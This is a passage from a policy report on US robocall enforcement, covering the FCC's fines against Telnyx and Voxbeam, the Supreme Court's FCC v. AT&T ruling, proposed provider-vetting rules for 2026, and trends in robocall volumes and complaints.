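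Telnyx's complaint about cooperation is harder to answer. It had reported the incident itself, and its lawyers warned that other companies would hesitate to do the same. The FCC could reduce this problem by publishing a discount on fines for providers that promptly report a failure. But Telnyx did not cooperate on everything. It refused the FCC's request to extend a one-year time limit by three months, and its lawyers then criticised the agency for rushing.

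The proposed fine hurt Telnyx before anyone had decided whether the company was liable. Martin, Crown and colleagues (2026) told the Supreme Court in *Brief of Telnyx LLC as Amicus Curiae* that the company had lost many customers and substantial revenue. The ITG suspended Telnyx's membership and took about a year to restore it. The FCC listed Telnyx among "bad actors" in a draft notice in November 2025 and kept the description in the final version after Telnyx objected. The case was still pending in February 2026, and the FCC has no deadline for deciding it. Communications Daily's *Settlement Unlikely in Telnyx Robocall NAL* (2025) quotes lawyers who expected the FCC to take an "all or nothing" approach.

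### Voxbeam and a simpler rule

The proposed fine against Voxbeam, the gateway provider accused of taking calls from an unlisted Czech company, also does not depend on what Voxbeam knew. According to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2026), the Czech company, Axfone, had been a customer since 2012 but placed no calls from November 2018 until March 31, 2025, when its account became active again. Over three days Voxbeam carried 60,873 of Axfone's calls to American numbers, and many of the calls displayed the numbers of large US banks.

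Voxbeam blocked Axfone less than a day after the first traceback request and then stopped more than 200,000 further call attempts. The FCC proposed the $4.5 million fine anyway, which comes to $2,000 for each of the 2,250 calls it had verified in detail.

This case seems less harsh than the Telnyx case. Both companies reacted quickly, but Voxbeam has a much weaker argument about fair notice. It was required to accept such calls only from listed companies, and it admitted that it had not looked Axfone up in the public register, which would have taken minutes. Telnyx had to judge which measures would be effective against a determined impostor, with little guidance from the rule.

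### The Supreme Court on juries

Telnyx also argued that the FCC could not fine it without a jury. The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to a jury in many civil cases, and in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for fraud through in-house proceedings. FCC commissioner Nathan Simington voted against the Telnyx notice because he believed that *Jarkesy* barred the FCC from imposing any fine.

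The U.S. Supreme Court resolved the question on June 4, 2026, in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.*, a case about mobile customers' location data. Eight of the nine justices sided with the FCC, which had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect the data. Both companies had paid, then appealed. One appeals court threw out AT&T's fine because no jury had been involved, while another upheld Verizon's.

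Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that an FCC fine does not violate the right to a jury because nobody has to pay it. The agency cannot seize money, and an unpaid fine brings no interest or extra penalty. If the company does not pay, the Justice Department can sue within five years, and the company can then have a jury trial in which the FCC's findings carry no weight. In *Jarkesy*, by contrast, the regulator could collect the penalty directly, for example from a person's wages.

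Justice Clarence Thomas dissented over the remedy, not the jury question. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), he would have returned the carriers' money and let them decide again what to do, because they had believed in good faith that they had to pay.

The FCC can therefore keep fining providers under its existing procedure, but the Supreme Court has said that a provider need not pay until the government wins in court. This makes little difference to people like John Spiller, who never paid, but matters more for established companies such as Telnyx or Voxbeam, which have money the government could collect and might previously have thought they had to pay. The Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may refuse to pay, although a trial is expensive and some will settle to protect their reputations.

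The ruling also makes the Justice Department more important, and its record on robocall fines is poor. If that continues, a provider with a good lawyer may reasonably decide to wait out the five years. The delay would also hurt an innocent company, which can't demand a trial and so may never get the chance to clear its name.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026) explains that if the government sues, the company can contest the law as well as the facts. In Telnyx's case, a court could decide for itself what "effective measures" means. That would help a provider accused of breaking a vague rule much more than one accused of skipping a simple lookup.

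The Court also stressed that the FCC may not use an unresolved fine against a company in other proceedings, though it may consider the underlying facts. Telnyx therefore has a reason to object when the agency treats the notice itself as a finding. This limit gives less protection against exclusion from the telephone network, which takes effect without a collection lawsuit, so the FCC now has even more reason to exclude a company rather than fine it.

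### Letting victims sue

Consumer groups want more people to be able to sue providers, so that enforcement depends less on the government. Currently, a scam victim can sue under the Telemarketing Sales Rule only if they lost more than $50,000. That is about 27 times the median loss to fraudulent calls reported to the FTC in 2025, which was $1,835 according to Crotty's *Reply Comments*, a July 2026 filing for the National Consumer Law Center and four other groups.

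The 1991 act has no such threshold, but the victim has to persuade a court that a company was involved enough to be responsible for a call it only carried. The National Consumer Law Center's *Strategies for Reducing Scam Calls and Texts by Holding Providers Accountable* (2025) proposes an explicit right to sue providers that assist or facilitate illegal calls. It also proposes reducing or removing the $50,000 threshold and letting individuals sue over violations of the FCC's technical and procedural rules.

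Private suits could work well where regulators are slow. Thousands of people may receive calls from one campaign, and a lawyer who represents them together can collect a share of the damages. The FCC took two years to act on the traceback records, which could support a private suit much earlier if victims could get them. Private suits would be less effective against a company with no assets, since a lawyer has little reason to sue it.

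The main objection is that wider liability would make providers turn away lawful customers. This is plausible because a provider that earns a tenth of a cent a minute would have to carry 500,000 minutes of calls to pay for a single $500 award. Refusing a lawful bulk caller, such as a pharmacy or a pollster, is safer if the provider earns little from the caller and could owe thousands of awards over consent it cannot check.

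There are signs that cautious providers already turn away honest customers. Telnyx attached customers' complaints about its fraud checks to its response as evidence that it was strict. It blocked half of its sign-ups, which is a large share, but nobody has published how many of those came from honest people. TCPAWorld complains that carriers block lawful calls, and said that a group called R.E.A.C.H. would ask the FCC to forbid this. Crotty's filing opposes identity checks for most prepaid mobile plans, because homeless people may have no address to give and survivors of domestic violence may need to stay anonymous.

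The strength of the objection depends on the standard of fault. If a victim had to prove that the provider knew about the illegal calls or consciously avoided knowing, serving a school or pharmacy would carry little risk, and a provider could protect itself by acting on warnings. If the provider were liable for every illegal call regardless of what it knew, it would have much more reason to refuse bulk callers. The National Consumer Law Center's summary does not specify which standard the group wants. Congress could address most of the objection by copying the knowledge test from the Telemarketing Sales Rule, but providers would then keep some of their current incentive not to ask questions.

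### Requiring a bond

Fines and private suits recover little from a company that has no money. H.R. 6152, the House version of the Foreign Robocall Elimination Act, would require voice providers to post a bond before doing business. A bond is a guarantee, usually from an insurer or similar company, to pay up to a fixed amount if the provider fails to meet its obligations.

The National Consumer Law Center supports bonds for internet telephone companies, which could be used to pay court judgments over illegal calls. If XCast had posted a bond, the government might have collected part of the company's $10 million penalty. Under the group's proposal, an originating provider could also lose its bond for falsely attesting to caller ID or letting unknown customers place calls.

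A bond could also improve vetting before any illegal calls are made. The issuer stands to lose money, so it has a reason to find out who owns the provider, what its customers do and whether it has appeared in tracebacks. Someone who closed one robocall business and opened another would have to convince an issuer as well as fill in the FCC's form. A company like Chase Tech, which submitted a medical article as its mitigation plan, would probably have found it harder to get a bond than to get into the database.

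Honest providers would also have to pay for a bond. An issuer knows little about a new company and may charge it a high price or refuse it, which would protect established carriers from competition. It is also hard to decide how large the bond should be. A bond that a two-person firm could afford would cover only a tiny part of the harm from a billion illegal calls, while a larger one could close many small firms that have done nothing wrong. Congress could base the amount on the number of calls a provider sends, so that a small office-phone company would pay little and a two-person firm sending millions of calls a day would pay much more.

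## 2026: from a flexible standard to prescribed checks

Congress would have to pass a law before the government could demand a bond from every provider, but the FCC can tighten the vetting duties on its own authority. Between April and July 2026, it proposed specific checks that would take away much of providers' discretion.

### Why the FCC changed its mind

The current rules require providers to know their customers and the companies that send them calls, but let providers choose how. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that opposes fixed checks, points out that the FCC defended this approach as recently as 2023. That year, the agency said an "outcomes-based standard" was most appropriate because callers keep changing their tactics.

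Three years later, the FCC (2026) wrote in a May 20 press release that some providers "evade or ignore" the duty to know who sends them traffic. In the notice it issued with that release, the FCC argued that some companies skip even the most basic checks because they want revenue from new wholesale customers, while others don't take the duty seriously. It cited SK Teleco, the provider behind the fake Walmart orders. The National Consumer Law Center had told the agency that repeated tracebacks kept downstream companies informed about SK Teleco's scam calls. Those companies were free to act on that information, but according to the Center they kept carrying the calls.

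The FCC has less evidence of how common this is. Its notice contains no estimate of how many providers vet badly, and the agency asks commenters what share would need new procedures. Numeracle, one of the companies it quotes on carriers' bad incentives, sells identity verification and could gain from stricter rules.

Weak enforcement could also explain why the flexible duty failed. The FCC proposed its first fine for poor customer vetting only in 2025, against Telnyx, and that case was still undecided a year later. Since almost no one has been penalized for breaking the rule, it has hardly been tested. But enforcement was probably weak partly because the rule was vague. The FCC expects specific requirements to give it a clearer basis for holding companies to account, and the long argument over what Telnyx should have done suggests that it is right.

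### What the FCC has adopted

The FCC also votes to "adopt" notices that only propose rules and invite comments, which makes its announcements easy to misread. As far as public reports show, the position in early December 2026 was as follows:

| Date of the vote | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| December 18, 2025 | Updated filings from internet telephone companies with direct access to numbers | Adopted |
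| March 26, 2026 | Certifications from everyone who receives numbers, including through resellers | Proposed |
| April 2026 | Identity checks on customers | Proposed |
| May 20, 2026 | Checks on upstream providers and stricter attestation | Proposed |
| July 22, 2026 | Tighter entry to the Robocall Mitigation Database | Proposed |
| November 19, 2026 | National security limits on direct access to numbers | Adopted |

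In its April notice, the FCC asked whether to require originating providers to identify new and renewing customers, verify the information, keep it, and verify it again later. ICLE describes this as a plan to collect government identification numbers and supporting documents from every such customer and store them for four years after the customer leaves, though the FCC raised the four-year period only as a question.

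The May notice covers upstream providers and call signing. The FCC would write the A, B and C attestation levels into its own rules and set requirements for using each. The company that serves the caller directly would have to choose the level. Providers could no longer accept unsigned calls over IP connections, or deliberately route a call over a network that loses the signature. The routing ban is aimed at the "laundering" that TransNexus suspects. The industry authority that controls signing credentials would also have to vet applicants more thoroughly and enforce its policies more often.

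In May the FCC said it was looking into dummy filings in the database, which someone could prepare in advance so that a robocall operation could start sending calls quickly. Its July notice proposes ways to keep such filers out, find those already listed, and stop removed ones from returning. It also covers audits. The agency wants to clarify who must register, because it worries that some companies don't regard themselves as voice service providers. In November, 49 attorneys general sent the FCC further suggestions, according to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*.

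The rule of November 19 is narrower than any of these. It applies to internet telephone companies with direct access to numbers, which they get from the national administrator rather than through another carrier. These companies will need new national security certifications and face a stricter authorisation process, even if they already have access, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. The FCC has barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access, as Mack (2026) reported in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*. The rule also restricts providers that use equipment from companies such as Huawei and ZTE, according to WVOC's *FCC Blocks Chinese Firms From U.S. Phone Number Access* (2026). The FCC was still considering whether to revoke authorisations already held by companies it considers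 security risks.

These limits follow from the December 2025 order, in which the FCC (2025) asked how to restrict access for companies on its Covered List, a register of equipment and services that it considers a threat to national security. The November rule will probably do little to reduce illegal robocalls, although FCC chair Brendan Carr presented it as strengthening the "first line of defense" against illegal robocallers. It screens companies by ownership and equipment, whereas the cases against SK Teleco and Digital Solutions rested on their calls and their failure to answer the FCC properly. Callers who spoof don't need a number, and others can rent numbers from a company with direct access.

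The March proposal on rented numbers would extend certification and disclosure duties to all providers that receive numbers, directly or indirectly (FCC, 2026). The FCC also asked whether to allow only one level of resale, according to PolicyRisk's *FCC Cracks Down on Robocall Enablers with Number Tracking Rules* (2026). A reseller could then supply numbers to its own end users but not to other resellers.

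### How the checks would work on one provider

The most detailed proposal is for the know-your-upstream-provider (KYUP) duty. It has five parts: information collection, compliance review, verification, monitoring and responsive action.

Suppose a company called Fernhill Voice asks a wholesale carrier to take its calls. Fernhill gives an address in Columbus and says it has been in business for eight years, selling phone lines to dentists and law firms. Its address is a virtual office, and its website is three weeks old. Under the current rule, a careless carrier might look Fernhill up in the database, call that a reasonable step, and connect it the same afternoon.

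Under the proposal, the carrier would first collect information from Fernhill itself. Fernhill would have to supply its legal name with supporting records, any other names it had used in the past three years, its bank and billing details, and the name of everyone who owns at least 10 percent of it. Its leaders would provide copies of their government identification and disclose any criminal or regulatory investigations from the past five years, including any into other companies they had run. Fernhill would also have to say whether another provider had ever refused or dropped it.

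The FCC wants a real place of business and excludes virtual offices, post office boxes and addresses that unrelated companies share. But a company that can't produce an item may explain why. Fernhill might say that its four engineers work from home. This could be true, since many honest internet telephone companies operate that way, so the virtual office alone would not show whether Fernhill is honest.

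The compliance review relies mostly on official records. The carrier would check that Fernhill's database filing exists and looks complete, which would have caught Chase Tech's medical article. It would then check whether Fernhill holds a signing credential, appears on either of two national security lists, or has faced FCC enforcement. A newly formed shell company could easily pass these checks because it has no history. Fernhill's traceback history would be more informative, but the FCC asked how easily carriers could obtain it. That may be difficult, since the quarterly traceback reports stopped after 2024.

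The enforcement check also includes preliminary actions such as proposed fines, so a company like Telnyx could lose wholesale partners over an unproven accusation. Carriers would not have to refuse the company on that ground alone, but cautious carriers might.

The carrier would have to verify what Fernhill told it by testing the phone numbers and email addresses, speaking to at least one owner or manager, and researching the company. It would find 60 unrelated businesses at the Columbus address, a stock photo used as the chief executive's portrait, and a billing email on the same domain as a customer it cut off last spring. The FCC lists all of these as warning signs, along with fake reviews, AI-generated portraits and payment in cryptocurrency.

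Fernhill's new website counts against it because the company claimed to be eight years old. For a company that said it was a start-up, a new website would be weak evidence, since every honest start-up has one. The email domain is more serious because operators of shell companies often return under new names. But a carrier that had never dealt with the earlier company would miss the match unless it shared records with a carrier that had, or hired the same vetting firm. The FCC would let carriers use such firms and hopes they will become clearing houses for this information.

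Suppose instead that Fernhill rented a real office, let its website age for a year, and the carrier accepted it. The carrier would still have to monitor it. In the third week, Fernhill begins sending 900,000 calls a day with an average length of 11 seconds, a pattern that does not fit how dentists use the phone. The proposal requires ongoing analysis of each upstream provider's calls but does not name the measures to use. The FCC asks whether it should name them, and points to an industry code that suggests the share of short calls, the average call length and the proportion of calls answered.

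Monitoring is probably the most valuable of the five parts, because documents and websites are easy to fake, while a mass scam campaign can hardly avoid making many short calls. A campaign can disguise these calls by mixing them with legal traffic or sending them in brief bursts, and the FCC asks whether fixed percentages would help counter this.

Finally, the carrier would have to refuse or drop Fernhill if it had no objectively reasonable basis for believing that the company was genuine, or if it had an objectively reasonable basis for believing that Fernhill was sending illegal calls or was likely to. Some facts, such as a missing database entry, would be decisive on their own. The FCC chose an objective test so that carriers could neither ignore obvious warnings nor use vetting as an excuse to shut out a competitor. A carrier that reasonably decided to cut off a provider would not be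 liable for that decision under the Communications Act or the FCC's rules.

The proposed timing is less convincing. The FCC asks whether carriers should have up to 30 days to evaluate new evidence and respond. Carriers would also have to give an existing upstream provider five business days' notice before disconnecting it. Fernhill could send 27 million calls in those 30 days, and about 6 million more in the following week if the notice period were added. ZipDX suggested cutting off a provider that does not resolve a problem within 72 hours, which would limit the total before any notice period to 2.7 million. A month may be fair for an unclear ownership record, but it is far too long for a scam in progress. The FCC could solve much of this problem by letting carriers block the suspicious calls while they investigate, but it raises that option only as a question.

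The KYUP rules would take effect at least 12 months after publication, and carriers would then have six more months to review the upstream providers they already serve. Even if the FCC adopted and published the rules in January 2027, some of those providers could go unreviewed until mid-2028.

### Removing the "high volume" threshold

The current KYUP rule covers only "a high volume" of illegal traffic, and the FCC would delete that threshold. A provider would have to take "affirmative, effective measures" to prevent upstream providers from transmitting any illegal calls. This is close to the duty that originating providers already have towards their customers.

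This would remove an advantage telemarketers now gain by posing as telephone companies and end arguments over how many illegal calls count as a high volume.

Some illegal calls are unavoidable for a large carrier, though, because it might take traffic from hundreds of honest providers, each of which occasionally gets a bad customer. If "effective" meant that no illegal call gets through, every large carrier would be in breach every day. The agency says it wants to catch carriers that serve companies no reasonable provider would accept, and it asks whether to hold carriers liable when they "knew or should have known" about the illegal calls. If it removes the threshold, it should adopt a test of that kind. Otherwise, companies that never dealt with the caller will repeat Telnyx's complaint about strict liability.

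### Why providers would face stricter checks than subscribers

The FCC acknowledges that it is asking for more in the KYUP notice than in the April notice on customers. Its main reason is that there are far fewer providers to check than customers. The database listed 10,872 providers in April 2026, while Americans had 471 million retail voice lines in June 2024, including 388 million mobile lines, or about 43,000 lines in total for every provider. The FCC adds that a telephone company will understand why it must answer such questions, while a family or a corner shop may not.

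The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because several carriers may have to check the same provider and one customer can have many lines. But even if every registered provider had ten upstream partners, carriers would have fewer than 110,000 relationships to review. A provider could also give the same file to all its downstream partners. Another reason to concentrate on providers is that most illegal calls seem to come through a few dozen of them.

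### Would a checklist help criminals?

ICLE's main argument for flexible standards is that providers know more than the regulator. An originating provider can see a customer's calls as they happen, and a uniform procedure would treat a rural household and a bulk-calling business alike. ICLE and CTIA, the trade association for mobile companies, also warn that criminals can learn exactly what to forge from a published checklist. The FCC would then need months or years to change the checklist. USTelecom warns that invented identities can pass fixed checks, and the cable association NCTA says stolen ones can too. INCOMPAS points out that criminals can also pass with credentials they obtained legitimately.

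The argument about information is correct for companies that want to stop illegal calls. It has little force for the carriers that kept taking SK Teleco's traffic, because they already had the information and did nothing with it. ICLE relies on blocking, traceback costs and damage to reputation to make such companies act. Those pressures work on a company that expects to stay in business, but they work badly on a two-person firm that can close and reopen under another name, particularly when the FCC takes two years to remove it.

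The warning about a roadmap for criminals is partly right too. Fernhill could pass the early checks with enough preparation. But an operator who uses several shell companies a year would have to pay for a real office and a plausible history for each one. The FCC makes this argument itself and does not expect to catch everyone. Its list would also be a minimum, so a carrier would still have to respond to new tricks it didn't cover.

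A fixed list appeals to honest carriers mainly because they can use it to see when they have done enough, but they can't do that with a list that is only a minimum. ICLE suggests keeping the flexible standard and, at most, adding a safe harbour that would protect a company from penalties if it gave high-risk customers and traffic extra scrutiny.

The consumer groups take nearly the opposite view of penalties. In Crotty's filing, the National Consumer Law Center and its allies want risk-based checks, a penalty for each call and no safe harbour. They reasonably fear that a careless company would do the minimum and then claim protection. But per-call penalties with no safe harbour could push providers to reject any customer with unusual papers, one of ICLE's main objections to the April notice. A compromise would be to give companies that complete the checks a safe harbour, which they would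 lose if they failed to act on a specific warning, such as a traceback request.

The industry is less united than ICLE's filing might suggest. TNS asked the FCC for clearer guidance on which vetting practices are good enough, and Verizon supported having the agency help develop best practices. The Cloud Communications Alliance conceded that some providers don't vet customers rigorously and that others knowingly serve scammers. The American Bankers Association, whose members' names and numbers scammers often misuse, supports the KYUP proposals.

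### Identity papers and access to a phone

ICLE's argument is strongest for ordinary subscribers. A telephone company that copied every customer's identity documents would be an obvious target for thieves, and customers could not change a stolen date of birth as they would a password. Many providers sell through independent shops, so copies could also end up with small retailers that know little about protecting them. Criminals would mostly submit stolen or invented identities, so the genuine documents on file would belong to honest people.

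Some people would not get a phone. Teenagers, foreign visitors and seasonal workers may not have the right American documents, and survivors of domestic violence and whistleblowers may have good reasons not to show theirs. A requirement to give an alternative phone number would exclude people buying their first line. Repeated checks could also cut off long-standing customers who had done nothing wrong, because they failed to answer a letter. INCOMPAS is particularly concerned about the elderly.

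The consumer groups share part of this concern and would exempt prepaid phones sold at retail. This seems sensible, because someone who buys one phone in a supermarket can't use it to place a million calls a day. But the exemption would leave a gap for SIM boxes, which use ordinary mobile accounts. The FCC could narrow that gap by requiring checks only when a person buys more than a handful of lines, so that everyone else could still buy a phone without showing identification.

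These objections matter much less for the KYUP proposal. ICLE's comments respond to the May notice, but nearly all their examples concern the customer checks in the April notice. Under KYUP, identity documents would come from the owners and managers of telephone companies, who have chosen to enter a regulated business. Students and hospital patients would not lose a phone line for lack of a driving licence, although customers of a wrongly rejected provider could still lose service.

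Even this smaller collection could help impostors, who already pose as real providers to get wholesale accounts. An honest provider might have to send copies of its owners' identification to a dozen downstream companies, and carriers would keep the information for at least four years. If one of those companies was dishonest or had poor security, an impostor could use the copies to pose as the provider. The FCC asks what safeguards would help. One possibility is for a vetting firm to examine each document once and give carriers only the result.

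Cost is the other main objection. NTCA, which represents rural telephone companies, argues that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms, and ICLE explains that these firms have fewer subscribers over whom to spread a fixed expense. This is probably true of customer checks, but the cost of KYUP depends more on how many companies send a provider traffic directly. A rural company that receives its calls from three large carriers would maintain three files, while a wholesaler with 300 upstream partners would maintain 300. The FCC expects minimal costs for providers that already vet properly, but it has no figures for the others and asks for them.

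### Will the end of per-minute charges remove the motive?

ICLE also argues that strict checks are becoming unnecessary because providers are losing the financial incentive to carry illegal calls. Telephone companies have traditionally paid each other per-minute fees, called access charges, for starting, carrying or delivering certain calls, and some companies generated pointless traffic just to collect them. The FCC has spent more than a decade moving to "bill-and-keep", under which each company recovers its costs from its own customers and charges other carriers little or nothing to exchange traffic. ICLE concludes that the extra revenue from an illegal call is approaching zero, but carrying the call still costs money.

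The change is incomplete, although ICLE writes that the reforms "have removed" these profits. In March 2026, the FCC was still only proposing to end the remaining charges, with a 24-month transition.

Even a complete change to bill-and-keep would leave the main source of income, payments from customers, in place. Bill-and-keep explicitly allows companies to earn money from their customers. The Ohio telemarketer is a customer of its originating provider, which is itself a customer of the first intermediate provider. The provider that charges 0.8 cents a minute and pays 0.7 cents to pass the call on makes $10,000 on ten million answered minutes. If lower charges between carriers cut its cost to 0.5 cents and competition cuts its price to 0.6 cents, it still makes $10,000. The telemarketer's bill falls from $80,000 to $60,000, so the reform could make illegal calling slightly cheaper.

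ICLE's argument about access charges holds for one kind of robocall. When someone dials a toll-free number, the business that owns the number pays for the call, and access charges pass some of that money back to the company where the call started. A robocaller and a dishonest provider can therefore make money by flooding toll-free lines with calls and sharing the fees. Ending the charges would end that scheme, but it would do nothing about recordings that threaten people with arrest, because those callers get their money from their victims.

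Past robocall volumes also give little reason to expect that finishing the reform of access charges will make providers vet the companies that pay them. Monthly robocalls more than quadrupled between December 2015 and March 2019, when the FCC was already reducing those charges. The totals include legal calls, and other calling costs were also falling, so the increase does not prove that the reform had no effect.

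## Did illegal calls fall? The evidence from 2019 to 2026

Nobody counts illegal robocalls directly, because call records don't show whether the recipient agreed to the call. The available evidence consists of complaints, reported losses, and estimates of total robocalls, which include legal ones. These measures have moved in different directions since 2019, so both the FCC's defenders and its critics can cite figures that support their view.

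### Calls, complaints and losses

YouMail, the call-blocking company whose users flag suspect messages for tracebacks, publishes the most widely cited count. It estimates national totals from the calls its users receive. According to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*, YouMail estimated 52.5 billion robocalls in 2025 and 52.8 billion in 2024, and its yearly total has stayed between about 50 and 55 billion for five years. YouMail also sorts calls into notifications, payment reminders, telemarketing and scams. The telemarketing and scam totals together come closest to a count of illegal calls, but they can include sales calls that people agreed to receive.

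Other companies' estimates differ a lot. In its report on 2020, TNS counted more than 77 billion unwanted calls in 12 months, well above YouMail's total for all robocalls, wanted or not, in any of the past five years. Each company's figures are therefore more useful for following a trend than for judging the size of the problem. These companies also sell products that deal with unwanted calls.

The FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* warns that nobody verifies the public's complaints. A person may stop complaining because the calls have stopped, because an app now silences them, or because earlier complaints achieved nothing. The FCC receives far fewer complaints than the FTC and can count one complaint under as many as three headings. The Congressional Research Service cites about 135,000 complaints to the FCC about unwanted calls in 2023. The counts under the FCC's four headings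 for that year add up to 135,268, so the Congressional Research Service's figure probably counts many complaints more than once.

Americans reported losing $1.1 billion to phone fraud in 2025, according to *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026), a study from the communications company Infobip. That figure leaves out losses that people did not report. A Gallup survey estimated losses to scams of every kind that year at about $68 billion, according to *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy* (Rupy, 2026), a lawyer's statement to a House subcommittee.

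The table compares these measures. The 2023 robocall total is calculated from Telecompetitor's *Top tier carriers strengthening robocall mitigation with signed traffic success*, which reports that volume was at least 4 percent lower in 2024.

| Year | All robocalls (YouMail) | Complaints to the FTC, year to September | Complaints to the FCC about automated calls and junk faxes | Complaints to the FCC about false caller ID | Median reported loss to phone fraud |
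|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5.2 billion in March | – | – | – | – |
| 2020 | – | – | 38,657 | 53,763 | – |
| 2021 | 50–55 billion | About 5 million | 46,189 | 57,075 | $1,200 |
| 2022 | 50–55 billion | – | 39,436 | 39,744 | $1,400 |
| 2023 | About 55 billion | 2.12 million | 31,042 | 31,594 | – |
| 2024 | 52.8 billion | 2.09 million | 33,137 | 29,180 | – |
| 2025 | 52.5 billion | 2.6 million | – | – | $1,835 |
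| 2026 | 4.2 billion in April | – | – | – | – |

Complaints to the FCC about false caller ID fell every year after 2021 and had almost halved by 2024. Complaints to the agency about automated calls fell by a third between 2021 and 2023, then rose by 7 percent. The FCC reports that complaints about sales calls to numbers on the Do Not Call Registry, which are not in the table, rose by 26 percent in 2024.

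### A fall, a doubling and a six-year high

There is some basis for the claims that robocall complaints have halved, that they have doubled, and that unwanted calls are at a six-year high. The claims cover different periods and different kinds of call.

The claim about halving is based on the FTC's December 2025 report that complaints about unwanted calls were about 48 percent lower than in 2021. Complaints were even lower in 2024, when the FTC spoke of continuing "this progress". Orrick's *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026) notes that, according to the FTC, robocall complaints remain well below their 2017 peak.

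Commsrisk, which tracks the FTC's data, found that robocall complaints doubled between December 2024 and September 2025. TransNexus' *FTC releases Do Not Call Registry Data Book for FY2025* also reports a rising trend that year, including a sharp jump in July that appeared in YouMail's data too. Comparing December with September makes the rise look steeper than it was over the whole year. Altwlkany and colleagues give the robocall share of FTC complaints as 52.7 percent in 2024 and 61.2 percent in 2025, which works out at about 1.1 million and 1.6 million complaints, an increase of roughly 44 percent. The FTC's count fell to zero in October 2025 only because the government shutdown stopped it from recording complaints.

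The six-year high comes from *Ringing in Our Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela 2025), a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund. It uses YouMail's count of scam and telemarketing calls, which averaged 2.14 billion a month in 2024 and 2.56 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The 2025 average was only slightly above the 2019 average, and it may not have lasted. Volume dropped to a multi-year low in October, and YouMail's chief executive, Alex Quilici, put the number of unwanted calls at nearly 30 billion a year, or just under 2.5 billion a month. The evidence for an increase over 2024 is much stronger than the evidence for a six-year high. Truecaller, a Swedish call-blocking company, also found that unwanted calls rose, from 2.7 to 3.1 billion a month.

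The total number of robocalls doesn't show this increase because it barely changed. Scam and telemarketing calls rose by about 16 percent, from about 26 billion of the 52.8 billion robocalls in 2024 to nearly 30 billion of 52.5 billion in 2025. All other robocalls fell from about 27 billion to 23 billion. Some of that drop may reflect the end of an election year, since political robocalls had soared in 2024.

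Murray and colleagues link the increase to a fall in the share of phone companies that have fully adopted call signing, from 47 to 44 percent. This is weak evidence because, as they point out, some companies may have started reporting more honestly after the FCC approved a $10,000 fine for false filings. A tiny reseller also counts as much as Verizon in the percentage.

Complaints are still far below their 2021 level even though YouMail's count of unwanted calls is back to about its 2019 level, which is harder to explain. Phones and carriers now label or silence many suspect calls, so people may notice fewer of them. Complaints also do not change in proportion to calls. Between 2024 and 2025, robocall complaints to the FTC rose almost three times as fast as YouMail's count of unwanted calls.

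Complaints about live callers have barely changed in six years, according to Commsrisk. The FTC's totals fit this, with between 960,000 and just over a million non-robocall complaints in each of the past three years. The fall in total complaints after 2021 and the rise in 2025 therefore came mostly from changes in robocall complaints.

Reported losses to phone fraud have risen. Tom Walker, a former fraud investigator for AT&T and T-Mobile, told the FCC that unwanted calls fell by 62 percent between July 2021 and December 2023, yet reported losses rose by 91 percent between December 2023 and September 2025. Commsrisk uses these figures to argue that cutting the number of calls does not cut fraud. That may be true, but the figures don't show it, because they cover different periods and unwanted calls were rising again in the second. The rise in the median loss per victim, from $1,200 in 2021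 to $1,835 in 2025, is a better reason to doubt that fewer calls mean smaller losses. Much of that increase exceeds inflation.

### The car-warranty calls

The best evidence that blocking works comes from the car warranty robocalls, which many Americans can quote: "We've been trying to contact you about your car's extended warranty." The recordings tried to frighten people with the cost of repairs, and reached people who had no warranty or even no car. According to Rupy, the callers placed more than 5 billion of these calls in three months of 2021. That is about 1.7 billion a month, more than a third of the robocalls YouMail counted in an average month that year.

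The FCC blamed a group of ten companies, including Sumco Panama, Virtual Telecom, Geist Telecom and Fugle Telecom. Six of the ten had "Telecom" in their names, which suggests the group had its own phone companies to put the calls on the network. Cutting off one would have achieved little, because the callers could have used another.

In July 2022 the FCC sent cease-and-desist letters and ordered every US provider to take steps against the calls. State attorneys general also acted against the campaign. The calls fell by 80 percent within 24 hours, and Rupy says the campaign almost disappeared.

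The 80 percent figure comes from the FCC's own penalty order, so the agency was reporting on its own success. Rupy also has a stake in the result, because he helped set up the Industry Traceback Group (ITG) and represents companies on robocall matters. But most of the campaign stopped in a day, and it is hard to think of anything other than the FCC's action that could have caused this, because prices, technology and public awareness do not change that quickly. The order probably worked because it applied to every provider at once, so the callers could not move to another carrier.

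The fine of almost $300 million cannot have caused the fall, because the FCC imposed it in 2023, a year after the calls collapsed.

Stopping the campaign did not reduce total robocalls for long. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (Wang, Delavar and colleagues, 2023) reports that Americans received a record 5.5 billion robocalls in October 2022, three months after the order. Some of these were probably legal political calls, since the midterm elections were a few weeks away. If the warranty calls had continued at their 2021 rate until the order, an 80 percent cut would have removed about 16 billion calls a year, or nearly a third of the total. But the yearly total stayed in its usual range and was about 55 billion in 2023. Either the campaign had already shrunk before the order, or other callers replaced the lost calls.

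According to Rupy, robocalls about holidays and timeshares fell by half in 2017 after the FCC acted, and illegal health-insurance robocalls fell by 60 percent in 2019 after the FTC acted. Both declines came before the TRACED Act, so pursuing callers could also work when the government did it. But the Congressional Research Service finds that call volumes often rebound after a major scam ends, as callers get around the new obstacle.

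Very few campaigns are big enough to affect the national total. Alliant Financial, a provider that the FCC removed in August 2025, allegedly generated about 78 million illegal debt-consolidation calls in four months, which was less than half a percent of all robocalls in that period. The FCC would have to stop more than 80 campaigns of that size to match the car-warranty calls.

### Where the callers went

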